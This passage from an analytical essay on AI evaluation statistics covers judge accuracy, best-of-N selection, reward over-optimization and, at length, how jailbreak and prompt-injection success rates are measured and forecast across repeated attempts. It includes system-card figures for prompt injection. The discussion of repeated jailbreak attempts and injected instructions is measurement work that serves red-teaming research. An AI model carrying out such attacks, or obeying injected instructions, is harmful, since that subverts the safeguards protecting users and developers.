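Sood's paper also raises doubts about which model was the judge. Citing the project's public repository, Sood reports that GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, produced the sample's judge scores and that GPT-5 produced its reference scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), the earlier study, also used GPT-5 for the reference scores, in the same version that Landesberg later names as the judge. If the 5,000-prompt study reused those reference scores, a GPT-5 judge would have been compared with GPT-5's own scores,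 and a correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low. Landesberg also reports a 40-prompt pilot in which GPT-5, scoring answers one at a time, reached a recovery of 79.8%.

A weaker model may therefore have produced the main scores, although neither of Landesberg's papers says so. The 21.0% should not be quoted as a measurement of GPT-5 until someone confirms which model was used. All five judges in the table show the difference between overall and within-prompt agreement, so that finding doesn't depend on which model it was.

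### Comparing answers directly

Landesberg also showed the judge two answers together and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed, and direct comparison was right about 78.5% of the time. (If a weaker model produced the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, some of this gain comes from the change of model.)

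Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four because it takes only one correct comparison. The judge picked the better of two answers 80.6% of the time, counting ties as half right. To pick the best of four, it has to prefer that answer to each of the other three. At the same accuracy, it would do so only 52% of the time if its errors were independent.

The test also included 500 pairs of one ordinary and one unhelpful answer. If both methods got all of these right, removing them would lower the two recoveries to about 15% and 58%. The gain would still be large, but the figures would still not be comparable with the 21.0% from the main study. The recoveries before removal match 2 × 0.605 − 1 and 2 × 0.806 − 1, so they appear to count every pair equally, whereas recovery in the main study gives more weight to large differences in quality.

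A stricter test used four answers per prompt and compared each with every other, which takes six comparisons. It also tried using only four of the six comparisons. The figures are recoveries:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring for both judges, and its six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, so chance may explain some of the difference. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts from the main study, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with direct comparison, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A developer who plans to choose among four answers therefore has to test the judge on four answers.

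A judge can also see the whole list at once. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model watched the video and picked one of the eight answers. A single answer was right 55.6% of the time, and a majority vote was right 58.9% of the time. At least one of the eight answers was right on 78.8% of the questions. The strongest selector, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, which closes 28% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. A much weaker selector, Phi-3.5-V, reached 51.8%, which is worse than picking at random. Each question has only six options, so some of the 78.8% must be lucky guesses that no selector could reliably identify.

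The comparison is harder to interpret when the selector can answer the questions itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% on these questions without seeing the eight answers, so seeing them added about eight points. On another benchmark, TempCompass, the model Muse Spark 1.1 beat the majority vote by almost eight points when selecting from the sampled answers. It scored about one point higher still when it solved the questions directly, so the gain over voting there came from using a stronger model.

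When all the sampled answers are wrong, better selection cannot help. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use the judge's criticisms to write new answers, then discard duplicates and select again. This method beat selection from the original answers in 9 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Noise in perfect selection

Recovery treats the highest reference score as the best possible result. This sets too high a standard for the judge when the answers are close in quality and the reference scores contain random error.

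Suppose four answers are equally good and their reference scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The highest score will be, on average, 1.03σ above the mean, so perfect selection appears to gain 1.03σ even though no answer is better than the others. Every judge therefore has an expected recovery of zero. The illusory gain grows with the number of answers, from 0.56σ for two to 2.07σ for 32 and 2.51σ for 100.

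In most cases the reference scores will reflect some real differences as well as noise. Let λ be the share of their within-prompt variance that comes from real differences in quality. A judge that knew the true quality of every answer would have a correlation of √λ with the reference scores, so by the earlier formula its recovery would be √λ:

| Share of within-prompt variance that is noise | Recovery of a flawless judge |
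| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 0% |

Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only proxies for quality but does not estimate how noisy they are. GPT-5.2's recovery of 69.4% puts a rough limit on the noise. If its errors are unrelated to those in the reference scores, λ must be at least 0.694², or 0.48. Noise would then make up at most about half of the variance, a flawless judge would recover at least 69%, and the main judge's recovery of only 21.0% would be due mostly to its own errors. But if GPT-5 produced the reference scores, GPT-5.2 may well make some of the same errors, and this calculation would count them as real quality.

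Tasks with objectively correct answers avoid this problem. Landesberg also ran the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, using correctness in place of the reference scores. Recovery was only 30%, which suggests that noisy reference scores aren't the main reason judges choose badly.

Near-duplicate answers make the reference a worse standard of comparison. Two of the four answers in the main study come from the same model with the same instructions, so they are equally good on average, although any two draws can differ. When they are near-duplicates, there is no real choice between them. The reference still scores them separately, and noise alone puts the higher score an expected 0.56σ above the average of the two.

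An evaluator can remove this bonus by scoring every answer twice, using the first set of scores to pick the best answer and the second to measure how good it is. An answer that won through a lucky first score is no more likely than the others to get a lucky second one. This works only if the errors in the two sets are independent, which they aren't when a model overrates long answers both times.

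### False acceptances

Some selectors, such as a test suite or a judge that decides whether an answer is correct, only accept or reject outputs. They can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones, and accepting wrong ones does far more damage when correct outputs are rare.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs on a task are correct. The selector accepts every correct output, but it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The probability that an accepted output is correct is therefore 100/595, or about 17%.

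Drawing more outputs does not change this figure. The table assumes that the system returns a random accepted output and fails if there is none:

| Outputs drawn | At least one correct | At least one accepted | Returned output correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 17% |

Sampling more outputs helps up to about a hundred, because the selector becomes more likely to accept at least one. Beyond that, coverage keeps rising towards 100%, but the extra samples add both correct outputs and wrong ones that the selector also accepts.

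In general, if a share p of outputs is correct, and the selector accepts correct outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then

odds that an accepted output is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

In the example, the selector multiplies the odds by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99. It would have to cut its false acceptances from 5% to about 1% for an accepted output to be as likely right as wrong. A weak model needs a stricter selector than a strong model does, because its correct outputs are rarer. In 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about this limit on resampling with imperfect verifiers. The same arithmetic applies to the judges that red-teamers use to score attacks.

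Checking each output twice helps only if the second check can catch mistakes that the first one missed. If the two checks make independent errors, both accept a wrong output only 0.25% of the time, and an output that passes both has an 80% chance of being correct. But if a test suite lacks the one case that a program gets wrong, the program will pass again when the same tests are rerun.

### Flipping a grader's verdicts

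In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured the effect of a faulty selector. A small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K problems. A program graded each final answer, and Hou reversed a fixed share of its verdicts at random before using them to choose one solution per problem.

| Verdicts flipped | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Odds multiplied by |
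| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.772 | no false acceptances |
| 10% | 0.531 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.287 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.211 | 1 |

The last column applies the odds formula, where f is the share of verdicts flipped and t is one minus f. A single solution was correct 20.9% of the time, so a grader with half its verdicts flipped was no better than a random pick. Majority voting, which needs no grader, scored 0.455, which is lower than the grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped and higher than the one with 30%.

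Grading errors reduce accuracy most on the hardest problems. If only one of the 32 solutions is correct, a perfect grader always finds it. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, the grader also accepts about three wrong solutions, and a random pick from the accepted ones is correct about 27% of the time. If 30% are flipped, it accepts about nine wrong solutions, and the chance of a correct pick drops to 7%.

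Hou attributes the loss to small score differences among the best candidates. That explanation fits a reward model with continuous scores better than a grader that only marks answers right or wrong, and false acceptances are enough to explain this result.

The same noisy verdicts did little harm when Hou used them as rewards in reinforcement learning. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact verdicts gave, while selection kept 57% of its possible gain. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors mostly cancel out, but selection depends on picking one output. The comparison is rough because only one training run used exact verdicts.

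Random flips are also a mild kind of error because they do not depend on a solution's content. Suppose six of the 32 solutions are correct and ten others give the same wrong answer. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, the grader accepts about five of the six correct solutions and one of the ten wrong ones, so a vote among the accepted solutions would usually choose the correct answer. If the grader instead mistakes that wrong answer for a correct one, it accepts all ten and the wrong answer wins the vote. A judge that misses an error in one output will probably miss it in near-copies too, so real judges may do worse than this experiment implies. Hou notes that it is unclear how far the results carry over to learned reward models, whose errors can be correlated.

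### When wrong outputs get the highest scores

With a pass/fail selector, accuracy levels off as the number of outputs grows. With continuous scores it can fall, as in this invented example. A model's outputs are correct 20% of the time, and a reward model gives every correct output a score of 7. It gives most wrong outputs a 5, but one output in a hundred is wrong in a way that earns a 9. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the pool contains a correct output and no 9:

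| Outputs drawn | At least one correct | Highest-scoring output correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 64% |
| 10 | 89% | 81% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 37% |
| 500 | above 99.9% | 0.7% |

Correct outputs score higher on average than wrong ones throughout. At first, drawing more samples helps because it is likely to add a correct output. Later, it mostly increases the chance of drawing an output that scores 9.

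Selecting or training more heavily on a learned score can keep raising the score while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse. This is usually called reward over-optimization, and the usual starting point is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022).

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when accuracy rises, stalls or falls. Best-of-N returns a correct output exactly when the highest score among the correct outputs is higher than the highest score among the wrong ones. As the pool grows, both maxima come from further into the upper tails of the two score distributions, so the averages matter less.

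If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n).

The second term grows without limit, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins, even if its mean is lower. With correct outputs marked c and wrong ones w, the results for large N are:

| Score distributions | Accuracy as N grows |
| --- | --- |
| σ_c > σ_w, or equal spreads and μ_c > μ_w | approaches 1 |
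| Identical distributions | levels off |
| σ_w > σ_c, or equal spreads and μ_w > μ_c | approaches 0 |

Yano and colleagues expect accuracy to level off very rarely on a single problem, because this requires the two distributions to match exactly. But their theory assumes continuous scores. With a pass/fail selector that accepts some wrong outputs, accuracy always levels off, because every accepted output ties for the highest score. Average accuracy over a benchmark can also level off if accuracy rises on some problems and falls on others.

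The first step can go in a different direction from the long run. Let A be the probability that a correct output scores higher than a wrong one, and p the probability that an output is correct. Two outputs yield a correct pick if both are correct, or if one is correct and it scores higher. Their accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A, and the change from a single output is

p² + 2p(1 − p)A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

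This is positive whenever A is above one half. Landesberg's test on pairs of answers measures something close to A, so a good result there predicts an improvement from one output to two, but it cannot be used to predict what happens with a hundred.

When the correct outputs have the higher mean and the wrong ones the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls. Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), so the wrong outputs catch up at about

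n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This number is extremely sensitive to the spreads. Suppose the means are one point apart and the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The 7 is only a rough guide, because the approximation for the maxima is poor in small pools.

Even when accuracy rises towards 1, it rises more slowly than coverage. On a single problem, the chance of drawing no correct output shrinks exponentially with the number of samples n, but in the theory the chance that an imperfect reward model picks a wrong output shrinks only roughly as a power of n.

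Yano and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by running six reward models on Brown and colleagues' logs of 10,000 samples per problem, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct outputs scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong outputs often varied more. The conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall therefore seem common, at least with these reward models. Some of the actual accuracy curves turned down, as in *Best-of-Majority*, while others rose slowly or flattened out.

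The theory also suggests a rule for when to stop sampling. Correctness labels aren't available in deployment, so the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct outputs. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the system calculates n* and stops once it has drawn that many outputs, with a minimum of 32. It then returns the output with the highest score.

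Yano and colleagues report results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model with the most frequent drops in accuracy. On problems where more sampling lowered accuracy, the early-stopping rule beat ordinary best-of-N and used far fewer outputs. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where more sampling helped, which is unsurprising because stopping early can only reduce accuracy there.

The rule assumes that one fitted distribution matches the correct outputs and the other matches the wrong ones. If the pool for a problem contains no correct outputs, the rule will still find two groups of scores and treat the higher one as correct. Repetition could also cause errors, because a reward model will probably give near-copies of one wrong answer similar scores, and the rule may treat a large cluster of them as correct. Yano and colleagues recognise that the fitted groups can be the wrong way round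 and add a safeguard, but they leave score distributions without two clear groups to future work.

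## Attack success rates for one attempt and for hundreds

Red teams attack an AI system to find out how it fails. A common test is the jailbreak, an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. A judge, usually another model, reads each response and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts is labeled a success.

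ASR@N is coverage with a harmful output counted as a success. It measures an attacker's chances well, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Its main weakness is that jailbreaks have no answer key, so the result depends on a judge that may misclassify outputs.

The term "attack success rate" is also ambiguous. If a red team makes 100 attempts at each of ten requests and succeeds once on each request, 1% of its attacks succeeded but its ASR@100 is 100%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between different quantities like these.

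### Any of 392 responses against one

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an older one called GCG. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

GCG generated one response per request, while Generation Exploitation generated 392, from which a scoring model picked one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 0.89 as the share of requests with at least one success among the 392 responses. This is a simplification, but in their own runs the scoring model's picks succeeded only modestly less often than the judge's own picks.

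With that many tries, even a tiny chance of success is enough. If each response to a request succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one of 392 does is

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98.

The comparison therefore can't show which method is better. Over 392 attempts, GCG's success rate could be anywhere from 0.31, if it always succeeds on the same requests and never on the others, to almost 1, if its successes are spread evenly across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well.

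Papers may define the same label differently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attack templates works. Others use it for the success rate of the best template across all requests. If there are two templates and each works on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### Why temperature changed one rate and not the other

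Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success of a single attempt stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

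At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate for a single attempt, but over 49 attempts the added successes far outnumber the lost ones.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

| Setting | Success probabilities of 100 requests | One attempt | Any of 49 attempts |
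| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low temperature | 20 requests at 1, 80 at 0 | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature | 20 requests at 0.8, 80 at 0.05 | 20% | 94% |

A developer who tested each request once would see no difference between these settings. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, one-attempt success rose more clearly with temperature.

### Plain requests repeated fifty times

If repeated attempts are enough to raise a success rate, a new attack should have to beat repeated attempts with the plain request. Published evaluations don't always include this comparison. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but their baseline was a single attempt with the plain request.

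Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. They sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests unaltered, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had reached 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others were below 0.6. (The main text names the model as Llama 2 7B Chat, but an appendix describes the runs on these requests as using the 13B version.)

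Chouldechova and colleagues say the 0.83 and the 0.88 can't be compared directly because they come from different judges, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. They conclude that plain repetition is a strong baseline, and that anyone who proposes a new attack measured over many attempts should show that it beats repetition.

Many of the requests were also less harmful than assumed in the evaluation. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests partly measures how often a model answers questions it is allowed to answer.

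### How judge errors add up

A judge can mark a refusal or a meaningless response as a success. With one attempt per request, the effect of such mistakes is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate, and let t and f again be the probabilities that the judge accepts a real success and a failure. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is equally accurate on two models but the comparison between them is unfair. Half of the attacks succeed against each model, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. But the measured success rate is 0.60 for the first model, where t is 0.90 and f is 0.30, and 0.46 for the second, where t is 0.76 and f is 0.16.

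The choice of judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from an earlier jailbreak paper in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the same attack's success rate was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Their formula covers a single attempt. Over many attempts, false positives accumulate, because one wrong verdict is enough to count the request as broken. If a model never complies and the judge's errors are independent, the apparent ASR@N is 1 − (1 − f)^N:

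| Attempts per request | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | above 99.9% |

If a judge mistakes one refusal in a hundred for a successful attack, then with 392 attempts per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 98% of requests. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 7,600.

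Missed successes matter much less than false positives, which more attempts cannot correct. A judge that misses one real success in five reduces the success probability of each attempt by a fifth, and the red team can make up for this with 25% more attempts.

By the same arithmetic, a false-positive rate of 3.5% over 50 attempts would produce the 0.83 for repeated plain requests even if the model had refused every time. There is no evidence that the judge was that bad. But a temperature of 2.0 can produce garbled text, and Huang and colleagues had found that their judge marked some responses containing only special tokens as successes, and they filtered these out. Reading one flagged response for each of the 160 requests would show how much of the 0.83 comes from real successes.

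Near-duplicate responses change this calculation. Suppose the 392 responses to a request form 13 clusters, and the judge gives every response in a cluster the same verdict. There are then only 13 independent chances for a mistake, and the apparent success rate on a model that never complies is

1 − 0.99^13 = 12%.

The judge still gets 1% of responses wrong on average, but its errors now come in groups of about thirty. Fewer requests are falsely counted as broken, but each of those has many apparent successes, which may look like strong confirmation even though they repeat one mistake. A reviewer who read one response from each cluster would find the error after reading at most 13 responses.

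Errors can also depend on the request. If a judge wrongly accepts every response to one request in a hundred and makes no other mistakes, its false-positive rate is still 1%, and the apparent ASR@392 is also 1%. To correct an ASR@N, the evaluator therefore needs to know both the overall error rate and how the errors are spread over requests and responses.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

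Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes a thousand attempts at every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict it from a smaller test. They assume that each request has a fixed success probability, that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, and that attempts at the same request are independent. For large N, the share of requests that survive every attempt is then approximately a constant times N^(−α), the power law that also described unsolved mathematics problems. (This α is a parameter of the Beta distribution, unrelated to the true success rate above.)

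A red team that has already measured success at n attempts doesn't need to know the constant. Dividing the surviving share at N attempts by the share at n attempts cancels it, which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

To find α, Feng and colleagues count the successes in n attempts at each request and choose the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. This method allows for chance in a small test, since a request with no successes in a hundred attempts might still have a success probability of 0.001.

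They tested the formula on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request, then used random sets of 100 to predict ASR@1000. The mean error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, had a mean error of 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the twelve results average 1.66.)

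We can learn little about forecasting from the simpler method's mean error of 12.04, because the method hardly makes a forecast. If a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, the method predicts no success in 1,000. If the request succeeded even once, its observed rate is at least 1%, and the predicted chance of success in 1,000 attempts is above 99.99%. The method therefore returns almost exactly the ASR@100 that the red team already had, and its mean error is the average rise in success between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

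That makes it possible to work through one of the paper's predictions. For an attack called text augmentation against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the simpler method returned 77.2%, so about 22.8% of requests had survived 100 attempts. The fitted α was 0.37. Ten times as many attempts multiply the surviving share by

(100/1,000)^0.37 = 0.427.

That leaves 9.7% of requests, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 90.3%. The measured value was 92.6%. Feng and colleagues' own prediction, averaged over five random sets of attempts, was 89.4%.

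The value of α also explains why the ranking of two attacks can change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation succeeds less often on one attempt than an attack called ADV-LLM, but it is ahead at 15 attempts. The fitted distributions reproduce the reversal:

| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM, fitted | ADV-LLM, measured | Text augmentation, fitted | Text augmentation, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
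| 1 | 26.7% | – | 14.7% | – |
| 15 | 52.1% | – | 55.9% | – |
| 200 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 90.3% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM has an α of 0.16. It works well on some requests and almost never on many others, so further attempts add little. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of the requests it had not yet broken still unbroken, compared with 43% for text augmentation. If real attackers make hundreds of attempts, a developer who tested only one attempt per request would defend against the wrong method.

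Feng and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a target success rate. In three tests with a target of 95%, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They mistakenly say in their discussion that a small α makes the required number of attempts modest, but their formula implies the opposite. By that formula, text augmentation would need about 6,000 attempts to reach 95% against GPT-4.1-mini, while ADV-LLM, which has a smaller α, would need about 25 million. The 25 million figure is far outside the range of the data and shouldn't be taken literally.

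The forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the paper's statistical checks, a Beta distribution fitted nine of the twelve combinations, fitted one marginally and failed to fit two. The largest error, 6 points, was in the marginal case. The Beta distribution also assumes that an attack on any request will eventually succeed given enough attempts. Feng and colleagues provide a version of the formula that allows for a share of unbreakable requests, but using it requires an estimate of that share.

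Independence matters just as much. If the hundred attempts at each request are copies of one, every request will show either 0 successes or 100. The best-fitting α is then close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no rise in risk from 100 attempts to 1,000. The red team would conclude that repeated attempts hardly help an attacker, although it had in effect tried each request only once. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found and fixed a fault of this kind in one arm of their experiment. They recommend reporting the median number of distinct responses per request divided by N.

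Judge errors also affect the forecast. If the judge independently marks each failed attempt as a success with probability 1%, every request appears to have a success probability of at least 0.01, so the measured ASR@1000 will be close to 100% whatever the model does. Even an accurate forecast of that number would not show how often the model complies. The forecast also assumes that the attacker repeats the same random procedure, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts may do better.

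### What a clean result can prove

Sometimes a red team finds no successful attack at all. The true failure rate might still be above zero, and the usual way to express this is an upper bound. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. For 300 prompts,

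(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1.0%.

A convenient approximation is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of showing no failures on the 520 prompts of the AdvBench benchmark, while a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance. A result with no failures is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate but poor evidence against a 0.1% rate. Reducing the chance of such a result below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

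Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's belief. Suppose a model's failure rate is either p or half of p. The odds in favor of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the multiplier is 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of nearly 14. With p at 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77, so the odds fall by only 23%. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company's research lab, and Kaur says the mathematics is elementary. The paper is useful because it shows that benchmarks of ordinary size can support claims about common failures but not rare ones.

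The calculation treats every prompt as a separate trial. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 300 prompts form 30 families of ten, and all ten prompts in a family always have the same outcome, the red team has only 30 trials:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 9.5%.

The 270 repeats add nothing, and the bound is nearly ten times higher.

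Real families will usually fall between these extremes. Kaur uses the formula for the effective number of samples, in which the 300 prompts are worth 300/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones if outcomes within a family have correlation ρ. Putting that number into the calculation gives a rough bound. Kaur recommends modelling the families directly instead, for example by letting their failure rates follow a Beta distribution. For a clean result on 30 families of ten, the two approaches give:

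| Correlation within a family | Effective number of prompts | Rough 95% bound | Bound from the Beta model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A clean result contains no information about ρ, since every outcome is the same. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from another model that fails, or assume a value.

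Choosing what counts as one trial is harder for human red teams and adaptive attackers. In Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has completed one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different person and no shared notes. One trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures lower the odds by a factor of less than eight. Interpreting a failed attack therefore requires knowing its success rate on safe models as well as unsafe ones.

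A bound on the success rate for one attempt per prompt also gives only a weak bound for attackers who keep trying. A one-attempt rate of 1%, which 300 clean prompts can't rule out, is compatible with an ASR@100 anywhere from 1% to 63%, depending on how the risk is spread over requests. To bound ASR@100, the red team has to make 100 attempts at each of many requests and count the requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

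A published count of prompts can also be impossible to convert into a rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses for each of those four prompts.

### Repeated attacks in system cards

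Developers publish system cards that describe new models' capabilities and safety tests. In 2026, the clearest examples of results reported over repeated attempts are for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email that an AI agent will read. Developers haven't settled on a standard number of attempts.

VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. For coding and computer use, it gives results at 1 and 200 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, from tests on internal connectors. VentureBeat found no published prompt-injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. For Meta's Llama, it lists a benchmark of 97 agent tasks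 but no results over repeated attempts.

An earlier Claude model shows how much the extra columns can matter. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the newer results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column below shows what would happen if every attempt were independent and had the average one-attempt rate:

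| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Same rate on every attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | above 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

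The measured rates are lower than the last column in every row. This could be because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others or because repeated attempts resemble each other, and these summary figures are consistent with either explanation. The figures also can't be compared across tests, because the environment and safeguards affect them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. In computer use, safeguards reduced the attack success rate against it from 78.6% to 57.1%.

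The newer benchmark replaced the one scored at 1, 10 and 100 attempts because Claude models had almost reached the older one's limit, according to a summary on TechFeed. The newer benchmark contains 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios, about forty per scenario. If outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, those attacks would carry about as much information as 229 independent ones. Opus 5 looks better than Opus 4.8 on this test, but the size of the improvement depends on only 28 scenarios and a fixed set of attacks.

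The Opus 5 card also includes a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios are independent and typical of what users meet, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. If many of them share a design, the bound is higher. However many attacks fail, the result doesn't cover attacks that the test left out. Willison (2026) makes this point about another prompt-injection test, saying that its 6,000 failed attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

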